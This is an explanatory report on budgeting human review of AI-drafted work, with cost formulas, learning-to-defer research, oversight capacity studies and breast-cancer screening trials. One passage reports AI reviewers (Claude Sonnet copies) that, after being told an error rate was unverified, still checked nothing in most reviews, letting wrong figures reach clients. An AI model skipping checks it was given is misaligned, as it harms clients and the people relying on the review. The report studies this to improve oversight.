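Suppose the firm buys a better coding model and the error rate in code changes falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The best review time drops from 63 minutes to 28, but escaped errors stay at 0.075 percent because reviewers sooner reach the point where another minute isn't worth its cost. The firm could keep reviewing for 63 minutes and cut escaped errors tenfold, but at its own prices the extra 35 minutes would cost more than the errors they prevent. Escaped errors start to fall only once the AI's error rate is below 0.075 percent, when review is no longer worth its cost and every error escapes.

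Reducing the search time, by contrast, lowers both the best review time and the escape rate. If automated tests and a clear list of what changed cut the average search from 15 minutes to 10, the best review time for code falls from 63 minutes to 46 and the escape rate falls from 0.075 to 0.05 percent.

Easier checking can lengthen review when the error rate is near the threshold, because some checking becomes worthwhile that wasn't before. For example, meeting summaries would be worth a few seconds of review each if a reviewer could find an error in under half a minute on average. Review gets shorter only when the error rate is more than about 2.7 times the threshold. Refund replies, at three times the threshold, are just above that level. The total cost of reviews and errors falls whether review gets longer or shorter. Lijo lists the effects of better AI models and easier checking among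 the model's predictions, and notes that both are untested.

*FactReview* (2026) gives some indirect support. It describes a tool that helps people review scientific papers by linking each claim to evidence, sometimes after running the paper's code. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who had the tool's reports found an average of 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 without them, and spent 74.1 percent less time. This fits the prediction, but the tool also points out problems itself, so part of the gain may come from reviewers accepting its list. The issues they found also may not all be errors that would have done harm.

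Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much of an AI tool's output a financial firm would have to review. The tests used four AI models on six kinds of document work, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances, and scored 5,093 pieces of output. A plain tool gives no sign of which answers are doubtful, so a person has to review all of them. When the tool had to cite its source and state its confidence in each answer, a reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop after 49 percent of the output. Ahuja set this cut-off on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, where the remaining errors stayed within a limit of 1 percent in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also re-read its own work took 2.3 times as long as the plain version but reduced the share needing review only to 44 percent, and errors stayed within the limit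 in 16 of 20 configurations.

This is evidence that a similar error limit can be met with less review, not that fewer errors escape. Ahuja calculated what a reviewer could skip, and no people took part. Much of the saving comes from sorting the output rather than making each item quicker to check. Suppose that stated confidence divides the firm's refund replies, which have an average error rate of 4 percent, into 450 that are wrong 1 percent of the time and 50 that are wrong 31 percent of the time. The large group is below the threshold and needs no review, while each reply in the small group warrants 12.6 minutes. Review time falls from 2,197 minutes a day to 629, and escaped errors fall from 6.7 a day to 5.2.

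The gain disappears if the confidence scores don't predict which answers are right. Ahuja found that when the tools summarized real fund filings, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at a level of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A firm has to test the confidence scores on each kind of task before it lets anyone use them to skip items.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

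A reviewer who believes the AI is better than it is will stop too early. If the reviewer thinks the error rate is *m* times lower than it really is, but still checks a little, review gets shorter by a·ln m minutes and *m* times as many errors escape. The net loss per item is

wa(m − 1 − ln m)

Suppose the firm's code reviewers believe that 0.5 percent of changes are wrong when the true rate is 5 percent. They spend 28 minutes on each review instead of 63, which saves about $35 per change. But the share of changes that go live with an undetected error rises from 0.075 to 0.75 percent, which costs $135 per change. The firm loses a net $100 per change, or about $6,000 a day, although reviewers appear in its records to be working more than twice as fast.

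Trusting the AI ten times too little costs much less. The reviewers would spend 98 minutes on each change and waste about $21. Small misjudgments matter little in either direction. Being wrong by a factor of two costs $4.60 per change if the reviewers are too trusting and $2.90 if they are too suspicious. The same formula applies when somebody underestimates the stakes by a factor of *m*. A firm can therefore use rough estimates of the AI's reliability and the stakes, as long as it avoids large optimistic errors.

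Lijo tested some of this on AI reviewers, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by Anthropic. These were the reviewers in the experiment described earlier, who checked client briefs and looked up much less when told a falsely low error rate. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings. In the prompt, looking up a figure counted as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 600, so checking all nine took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong.

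When the AI reviewers knew the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but in 96 percent of reviews they looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At an error rate of 2 percent, they checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5 percent, they checked everything in just over half, and from 10 percent upward they checked everything in every review. In effect they followed Deming's all-or-none rule. That would have been the best policy if partial checks were worthless, but a single lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors and three lookups caught 48 percent. Even so, the reviewers lost little by rarely making partial checks, at most about four minutes per draft by Lijo's rough estimate.

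A warning did not undo the harm from a false error rate. One group's prompt gave the false rate of 3 percent and said to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures reached the client in 17.5 percent of that group's briefs, compared with 22.5 percent without the warning. Anyone configuring an automated reviewer this way would do better to correct or omit the rate than to add a warning.

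The experiment provides little evidence about people. It used one reviewing model, which could do the arithmetic because its prompt contained the prices, and the study had only 540 short sessions. Lijo also had to plant the errors, because the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so the experiment also could not test whether the rate of escaped errors stays fixed as the AI improves.

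### Setting a price or a cap

The rule so far treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $20,000. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $20 million should treat the first as worse. It can do this by using a larger figure for the stakes in the formula, or by capping the share of items that may go out with errors.

If the invented firm decides that no more than 0.01 percent of code changes may go live with an undetected error, each review must last a·ln(q/cap) minutes, which is 15 times the natural logarithm of 500, or 93 minutes. This adds half an hour to each change and about 1,800 minutes to the firm's daily review time. The cap implicitly prices an escaped error at wa divided by 0.01 percent, or $150,000, because a 93-minute review would be the best choice without a cap if an error cost that much.

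A manager who sets this cap while valuing an escaped error at $20,000 is being inconsistent or has left something out of the $20,000. The extra half-hours cost an average of $46,500 per error prevented, rising to nearly $150,000 for each of the last few. Managers can notice this before they commit if they work out the implied price. They may decide that $150,000 is reasonable because one bad change could take the whole service offline, or they may relax the cap.

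A cap and a price also lead to different results when checking gets easier. If the search time for code falls from 15 minutes to 10, a firm with the cap cuts its reviews to 62 minutes, and 0.01 percent of changes still go live with an undetected error. With the $150,000 price, the firm's reviews take 66 minutes, and the share falls to 0.0067 percent. An advantage of the cap is that an outsider can see whether the firm kept to it without agreeing on what an error costs.

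### Losses that resist pricing

Safety regulators have put a dollar value on preventing a death for decades. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

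A hospital could use such a figure to set review times. If one in 1,000 uncaught errors in AI-drafted medication instructions killed a patient, deaths alone would add $14,200 to the average cost of an uncaught error. If reviewers cost $1 a minute and took 10 minutes to search each instruction for errors, checking would be worthwhile when more than about 7 in 10,000 instructions were wrong.

The dollar value of preventing a death is still disputed. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its policy of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in a Federal Register notice (2026). W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University had told the commission that it had "no sound rationale" for the doubling. The dispute matters less for a review budget than for product rules, because doubling the stakes adds only about 70 percent of one average search time to the review, or seven minutes when an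 average search takes ten.

British safety law deliberately favors caution over an even balance of cost and benefit. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this, explains that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test the courts set out in a 1949 case about a coal mine. *ALARP*, a paper on the principle, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that cost $2 for every $1 of benefit, while the British test may require it. The greater the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before an employer can refuse. HSE has no formula for where the limit lies.

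The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the files of UKOPA, a British pipeline operators' association, expresses the test with a "disproportion factor". A measure is not worth taking if it costs more than its benefit multiplied by this factor, which starts at 1 and rises with the danger. In a review budget, the factor multiplies the stakes. The firm's cap on code errors raised the implied stakes from $20,000 to $150,000, which amounts to a factor of 7.5.

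Above some level of risk, the British approach disregards cost. Draft principles in UKOPA (2004) rule out activities in an "unacceptable" region "irrespective of cost", unless they can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep them. An organization can combine the two methods in the same way by calculating the review time from the price and from the cap, then using the longer one. If no realistic amount of review would meet the cap, the organization should not use AI for the task in its current form.

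It is harder to put a monetary value on rights than on deaths. A firm can estimate how much money and time a claimant loses to a wrongful denial, but that estimate leaves out the claimant's right to a correct decision. Asking people what they would pay for that right gives the lowest figures for those with the least money. An agency can follow a legal minimum for checking, such as Canada's, without valuing the right, but it must still estimate the stakes to decide how many minutes to spend above the minimum.

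### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, each item has at most one error. If an item can contain several unrelated errors, the rule still works when *q* stands for the average number of errors per item. But errors in AI drafts often have a common cause. If the AI misread a customer's request, every paragraph of its reply may be wrong, so a reviewer who finds one mistake should look harder at the rest or start again. Lijo also worked out that when reviewers stop at the first error they find, escaped errors are no longer constant but rise slightly as the AI improves.

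Under the exponential curve, a reviewer never finishes looking. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, calls the curve a very conservative estimate of what a search achieves, because an orderly search wastes less effort. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, enough effort to sweep an area exactly once finds the object 63 percent of the time if the searcher wanders at random, and every time if the sweeps are perfect. Someone who compares every figure in a short letter with its source is close to a perfect sweep, and should stop once every figure is checked, even if the formula gives a different amount of checking. When Lijo replaced the exponential with two other curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but reviewers who trusted the AI too much still never took longer or let fewer errors through.

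More seriously, some errors can't be found by reviewing the item. If a claimant's letter never reached the file, reading the file won't show a reviewer that the denial is wrong. Suppose a fifth of the errors in the firm's claim denials are of this kind. The best review time falls slightly, from 27 minutes to 25, because reviewers can find fewer of the errors. The share of denials that go out wrong rises from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent, and three-quarters of those contain errors no reviewer could have caught. A better AI does help with these errors, because each one it avoids is one fewer that goes out.

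The rule also requires an error rate, *q*, which the firm can only estimate, mostly from audits. Because the expected loss is proportional to *q*, the firm should use the average of the rates it considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a supplier has just updated the coding model. The firm thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that 0.5 percent of changes are now wrong, and a one-in-ten chance that the update went badly and 20 percent are. The average is 2.45 percent, which calls for 52 minutes of review per change, compared with 28 minutes if the firm planned only for the more likely case.

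## Sharing out a fixed number of reviewer hours

At $1 a minute, the invented firm's reviews add up to 7,060 minutes a day, enough work for about 15 people. Suppose the firm has only ten reviewers, who can spend 4,800 minutes a day checking. It has to cut 2,260 minutes from somewhere. (All the firm's figures are still illustrative.)

When reviewer time is short, a minute spent on one item is taken from another, so it costs whatever it would have saved there. The firm can therefore keep its rule for the best review time, V = a·ln(qL / wa), and raise *w*, the cost of a minute, until the reviews fit into 4,800 minutes.

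### Finding the price

The firm can find the right price in a few steps:

1. For each task worth reviewing, multiply the number of items a day by the search time. That gives 2,000 for refund replies (500 × 4), 900 for code changes (60 × 15) and 400 for claim denials (40 × 10), or 3,300 in total.
2. Raising the price from $1 to *w* shortens each review by a·ln w, so it takes 3,300·ln w minutes off the day's total.
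3. The firm needs to lose 2,260 minutes. So ln w = 2,260 / 3,300 = 0.685, and *w* is about $1.98.
4. Shorten each review by 0.685 times its search time. Refund replies lose 2.7 minutes and keep 1.7, code changes lose 10 and keep 53, and claim denials lose 7 and keep 20.
5. If a review time comes out negative, set it to zero, leave that task out and start again. Here this happens only if the firm has fewer than about 3,435 minutes a day, when refund replies stop being worth any review.

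After a review of the best length, an item's remaining expected loss is *w* times *a*, or about $30 for a code change. The table compares the resulting daily losses with the losses if the firm gave each of the 2,600 items 1.85 minutes.

| Task | Best review time at $1.98 | Daily loss from escaped errors | Daily loss if every item gets 1.85 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 0 | $1,000 | $690 |
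| Refund replies | 1.7 min | $3,970 | $3,780 |
| Production code changes | 53 min | $1,790 | $53,050 |
| Claim denials | 20 min | $790 | $4,990 |
| Total | 4,800 min a day | $7,550 | $62,510 |

With the same ten people, the firm loses about $62,500 a day under equal treatment and about $7,500 under the other plan. Equal treatment is hardly better than no review, which would cost $73,000 a day, because more than three-quarters of the reviewers' time goes to meeting summaries.

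Most of the improvement comes from getting the proportions roughly right. If a manager cut every review in the original plan by 32 percent, the firm would lose about $8,250 a day, only $700 more than with the best plan. This uniform cut takes too much review time from code changes, which should lose 16 percent, and too little from refund replies, which should lose 62 percent.

An organization can test its current allocation by calculating how much one more minute of review would save on each task, which is the expected loss left in an item after review divided by the search time. Under the equal split, another minute would save 7 cents on a meeting summary and $59 on a code change, so the firm should move minutes from summaries to code. It should stop when another minute would save the same amount on every task it still reviews, which is $1.98 under the best plan. The first minute spent reviewing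 a summary would save only 10 cents, so summaries get no review.

Koopman solved this problem for naval search, where a fixed amount of effort had to be divided among several places. *Counting the Bandages* summarizes his solution as searching only the places where the target is likely enough to be, and dividing the effort so that every place searched ends up equally likely to still contain it. The firm's tasks differ in their stakes and in how long they take to search, so the firm instead divides reviewer time so that one more minute would be worth the same on each task it checks.

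### When review holds up other work

The calculation so far treats the day as a single pool of 4,800 minutes. In practice, tasks arrive unevenly and wait in a queue, so how much a minute of review takes away from other tasks changes from hour to hour. Bartolucci and Vivo's model measures this loss as the total waiting that an extra minute causes for the tasks behind it. The loss is very small when the team has plenty of spare time, but it quadruples if spare capacity halves while tasks arrive at the same rate and vary as much in length.

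A reviewer in the model glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and checks it only if that chance exceeds the review threshold. The threshold is again *wa/L*, so it rises with congestion. The price of review depends on the queue, and reviewing adds to that queue. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a price that leads reviewers to do just enough checking to produce that same price.

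In the worked case, drafts arrive at a constant rate but a larger share of them become risky. Because risky drafts need longer checks and more repairs, the team is busy 62 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the average wait grows from 45 minutes to an hour and three-quarters. (All times here take the model's unit of time as an hour.) An extra minute of review must now bring three times the benefit to be worth spending, and the chance of being wrong at which a draft gets reviewed rises from 10.6 percent to 32.9 percent. A reviewer who would have spent 26 minutes on a draft with a 25 percent chance of being wrong now doesn't open it, and a draft with a 50 percent chance gets 13 minutes instead of 46.

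The thresholds are high partly because, in the example, an escaped error does only as much harm as four tasks each waiting an hour. If it did ten times as much harm, the threshold at any given price would be a tenth as high.

The model also keeps the loss from an escaped error fixed when the team gets busier, which is questionable if the same team has to repair it. Repairs in the worked case take 1.5 hours on average, and at the higher price that time alone is worth almost the entire loss the model assigns to the error. If the loss covered only harm to other people, and repair time were added at whichever price applied, the threshold would rise from 8 percent at the lower price to 17 percent at the higher one. Reviewers would still check less under pressure, but the reduction would be smaller than with a fixed loss.

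A team can also get stuck in a congested state. Bartolucci and Vivo find that more than one price can be consistent with the same workload. At a low price, reviewers check carefully and few errors come back, while at a high price they check little and repairs help to keep them busy. The paper's figures describe the less congested state, which a team would naturally reach from a light workload. The model doesn't show how a team gets from one state to the other, but temporarily adding staff might be enough to clear the repairs and bring the price back down.

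### When AI relieves an overloaded team

AI helps an overloaded team catch up only if review and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, and 15 percent of drafts need repairs that average about 2 hours 20 minutes. Repairs therefore add an average of 21 minutes per task, bringing the total to 51 minutes, nine fewer than by hand. If 25 percent of drafts needed repairs, the total would be 65 minutes, and AI would make the overload worse however quickly it wrote the drafts.

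A small saving also means the team has to use AI for much of its work. Suppose 110 of these tasks arrive when the team has 100 hours for them. Without AI, the team would be ten hours short. If AI saves nine minutes a task, the team must use it for about 67 of the 110 tasks to keep up. If 120 tasks arrived, the team would be two hours short even if it used AI for all of them.

A team can keep up with its work and still respond slowly, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. In the same example, if a team is busy half the time when working by hand, switching to AI raises its average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, even though tasks take less human time on average. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time working by hand.

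Before relying on any of these comparisons, an organization needs to track errors that get past the team. If customers or another department fix them, using AI will look cheaper than it is.

### Deciding which person gets which case

The firm's plan treats all reviewers as interchangeable, but one analyst may be good at spotting forged documents and another at spotting false addresses. Research on *learning to defer* develops software that learns which cases to pass to a person and, in some versions, which person to pass them to.

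*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases between an AI and human reviewers. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about a case, and another uses past decisions to estimate the same for each reviewer. A third program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, to get as many right as possible without exceeding any reviewer's limit.

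Assigning a batch of cases together helps because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana would be right about the first case 95 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, while Ben would be right 90 and 60 percent of the time. Each can take one case. A manager who goes through the cases in order, picking the best available reviewer for each, would give the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them raises the average to 1.8.

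Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent applications for bank accounts. The applications and the nine analysts were synthetic, though the applications were based on a real bank's data. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 percent. It clearly outperformed the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost least, its results could not be distinguished from those of assigning cases at random.

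The test fixed how many cases each analyst and the AI would handle, usually a tenth each. It therefore measured the benefit of matching cases to people and did not address how much human time to spend in total. Unlike earlier methods, this one can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case, which is what most offices have. It can also mislead managers, because the best analyst's record will look worse if that analyst gets the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally assigning cases at random, which gives a fair comparison and fresh data for the software.

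DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as reliable on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a newer method that allows for reviewers who tire. FALCON learns to choose between the AI and one person for each case, with a limit on the person's share of the work. It tracks how many cases the person has already handled, so it may send a hard case to the person early in a session and a similar one to the AI later.

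Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, with simulated people whose accuracy first rose and then fell. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different splits of work between person and AI, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the everyday objects, the advantage was 0.8 points when the simulated person's accuracy stayed high and 5 points when it fell quickly, with methods trained for each pattern. An organization with short review shifts would therefore gain little from using FALCON.

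FALCON assumes how reviewers tire and treats every case as equally tiring. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so its method can adjust when a reviewer recovers after lunch. In simulations, the method did better than standard methods that ignore time. But it needs prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right, which is available when a test exposes a faulty code change within minutes but not when a wrongful claim denial is discovered on appeal months later.

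None of these tests used working reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much an office would gain. In a team of ten, a manager who knows what each reviewer is good at could probably get much of the benefit by assigning the work by hand.

### Reserving hours for the top tier

Many managers will prefer the simpler rule of reviewing the most serious work fully, then spending whatever time is left on the rest. If the firm gives code changes their original 63 minutes and the remaining time to claim denials, each denial gets 25.5 minutes and refund replies get nothing. The firm then loses about $8,370 a day, only $820 more than with the best plan.

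The rule doesn't work if the top tier's requirement is too strict. The firm's earlier cap on code errors required 93 minutes of review per change, so sixty changes would take about 5,600 minutes, more than the whole team has. The firm would have to make fewer changes, relax the cap or find more reviewers.

Reserving hours makes more sense as protection for people outside the firm. If the number of code changes doubles to 120 a day and the team stays the same size, the price of a minute rises to $5.73, refund replies get no review, and the time for each claim denial falls from 20 minutes to less than 10. The claimants' cases are as serious as before. If the firm believes it owes claimants a certain level of care, or the law requires one, it should set aside the minutes for that care before allocating the rest.

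Guaranteeing 27 minutes for each claim denial on an ordinary day leaves 3,720 minutes for everything else. The price of those remaining minutes rises to $2.18 a minute, and the firm's total loss increases by about $170 a day.

### What to do when the queue is full

Even a team that plans well will sometimes have more work than it can review. It can hold the extra items until a reviewer is free or let them through unreviewed. It should decide which in advance, because a reviewer facing a long queue at the end of the day will probably let items through without checking them.

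*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk tier. When the load goes over the limit, the organization must slow the work down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The report does not include letting work through unreviewed among these options, although it allows automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions without a person.

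The firm can compare what a delay costs with what the review would save. Reviewing a code change reduces its expected loss from $1,000 to $30 and uses $105 of reviewer time at $1.98 a minute, for a net saving of about $866. The firm should hold the change overnight unless the delay would cost more than that, as it might if the change fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. The net saving is $90 for a claim denial and only 78 cents for a refund reply. Keeping a customer waiting another day could easily cost more than 78 cents, so refund replies should go out without waiting for review.

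Some work has to wait regardless of this comparison. A Canadian department with a Level III system can't let decisions through when its officers are busy, because a person must make each one. When officers are short of time, claimants will wait longer, and they also suffer when a benefit they need arrives late.

Holding work helps only with temporary peaks. If the firm kept its original review times with ten reviewers, it would fall behind by another 2,260 minutes every day. After a five-day week the backlog would be 11,300 minutes, more than two full days of work for the whole team. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models the same problem for software teams. In its simulation, unresolved escalations carry over to the next work period, and AI agents escalate more often as shortcuts pile up in the code, so a team that puts off maintenance adds to its queue.

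Low-value escalations can fill a queue quickly too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million. Checking these at a minute each would take the firm's ten reviewers more than two days. Escalating everything can even let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes unreliable after 50 reviews. When an AI agent escalated 72 percent of its actions, 22 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39 percent when it escalated everything. The result depends on how fast Turan assumed the reviewer would tire, so the best share to escalate could be quite different for a real team.

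A team also needs some slack, because if it plans to be busy every minute, its queue will grow whenever work arrives unevenly. If the firm schedules only 4,320 of its 4,800 minutes, the price of a minute rises to $2.29 and losses from escaped errors increase by about $1,000 a day. In return, reviewers get to most items promptly and have time for an unexpectedly difficult one.

### When to hire

The firm can also use the price of reviewer time to decide when to hire. If that price stays above what a new reviewer costs per minute, the firm is losing more to errors by not hiring than it would pay in wages. At $1 a minute, another reviewer costs $480 a day. The first extra reviewer would reduce the firm's losses by about $890 a day, the second by $770 and the third by $660. The fifth would save about $495, just above the cost, and a sixth would not be worth hiring.

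The firm should look at the average price over several months before it hires anyone permanently. If the price reaches $4 in the last week of each quarter and is otherwise below $1, borrowing trained staff for that week makes more sense. New reviewers also need time to learn the work, and experienced reviewers check fewer items while teaching them.

Making errors easier to find may be a better investment than hiring. If automated tests cut the search time for code changes from 15 minutes to 10, the firm's losses would fall by about $2,000 a day with the same ten reviewers, more than two extra reviewers would save. The price of a minute would fall from $1.98 to $1.51, and refund replies would get 2.7 minutes of review instead of 1.7, even though the refund work itself hadn't changed.

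## Breast-cancer screening: a tested case of moving review to the riskiest items

The invented firm saved review time by sorting its refund replies by risk. Researchers have tested this idea on hundreds of thousands of women in breast-cancer screening. AI software scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the score affects how much attention radiologists give it. The radiologists were looking for cancer, not checking an AI system's work, but they faced the same budgeting problem, with many similar items, very few bad ones and too few experts.

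### The Swedish trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Sweden, standard screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, so nearly all second readings confirm that a scan is normal. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could identify which scans need a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score and, for mammograms scoring 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious spots after first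 looking without them. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of mammograms, and readers had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. They are the nearest equivalent of errors that get past review. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate. The counts of readings, recalls and cancers come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

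| | AI-supported group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
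| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With 44 percent fewer readings, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

The trial is good evidence that dropping most second readings did not let many more cancers through, but it does not establish that fewer got through. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening would not lead to over 20 percent more, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

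### Where the readings went

The AI-supported group needed 48,444 fewer readings. Of the remaining readings, 53,043 were first readings, one for each woman. Another 3,800 were second readings of scans that scored 10, and 368 were second readings of scans the software had failed to score. The other 4,000 or so took place at consensus meetings, where two radiologists look at a difficult case together.

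About 87 percent of the remaining effort therefore still went to first readings, one for every woman. The women at highest risk had two readers, as they would have without AI, but 48,875 women, or 92 percent of the group, had one reader instead of two. The riskiest scans got a larger share of the readings because the rest got fewer.

An earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows why this had so little downside. It breaks down by risk score the cancers found in about 40,000 women in the AI-supported group. The last column below uses the paper's assumption that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, and leaves out consensus meetings.

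| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 102 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.2 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 33 minutes |

A second reader of the low-scoring scans would probably have needed more than 102 hours to find each additional cancer. Nobody measured the time actually saved, but at 50 scans an hour, the readings saved in the full trial would have taken about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work.

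Using fewer readers cannot by itself explain why screening found more cancers. The increase probably came from marking suspicious spots and showing readers which scans were high-risk. Lång and colleagues had hoped for this because they expected readers to look harder when they knew cancer was likely and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. The trial introduced the marks, visible scores and single readings together, so it can't separate their effects. A firm that copied only the rule for assigning second readers should expect to save time, but not to catch more errors.

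A newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, did add checking for the riskiest women. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes how the trial compared women who had an extra MRI scan with women who did not. All 1,315 had normal mammograms but high AI risk scores. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women with the extra scan had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimeters, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 women without the scan. Those rates imply fewer than 35 such cancers in the whole trial, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Because all the women had high scores, the trial shows that a stronger check helps such women but not that AI is the best way to choose them.

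### The German study

PRAIM, a study in Germany's screening program, kept two readers for every scan and used AI to influence how closely they looked. It followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 57 percent of scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a reader using the software marked one of these suspicious scans as clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the reader to reconsider.

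Readers spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The alert appeared for 2,233 scans, and readers changed their minds about 1,077 of them. Of those women, 204 had cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

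That adjustment is the main reason to put less weight on PRAIM than on MASAI. PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom feature. As a result, the AI group had more of the easy scans, and a plain comparison of the two groups would have mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of these choices.

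Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They reweighted the data so that the groups matched on who read the scans and how the AI had tagged them. Before reweighting, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. Afterward, the gap in cancers more than doubled and the gap in recalls reversed. The method held up in several checks, but it can correct only for differences that the researchers knew about and measured. Random assignment, which MASAI used, also balances differences nobody thought of, apart from chance. Researchers at Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the PRAIM paper.

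PRAIM is still useful because it covered more sites, more radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. It also gives a first idea of what might happen if nobody read the scans that the software tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the AI group would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the control group, with 15 percent fewer recalls, but would have missed the 20 cancers that readers found among 154,891 such scans. They made this calculation afterwards, and it can't count cancers that both the software and the readers missed, which may take two or three years to appear.

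### Objections and replies

The most serious medical objection is overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have caused harm. In MASAI, screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Either AI found many of the other cancers long before they would have caused symptoms, or some would never have caused symptoms. Higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if they are harmless. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent, compared with 73.8 percent in the standard group.

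Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind that doctors want to find early. Cancers confined to the milk ducts are the most likely to be harmless, and both groups had three low-grade ones. That is encouraging, though PRAIM also found more cancers confined to the ducts, 1.4 per 1,000 women rather than 0.8. The next round of screening should provide better evidence, because fewer cancers should appear then if AI really found them early.

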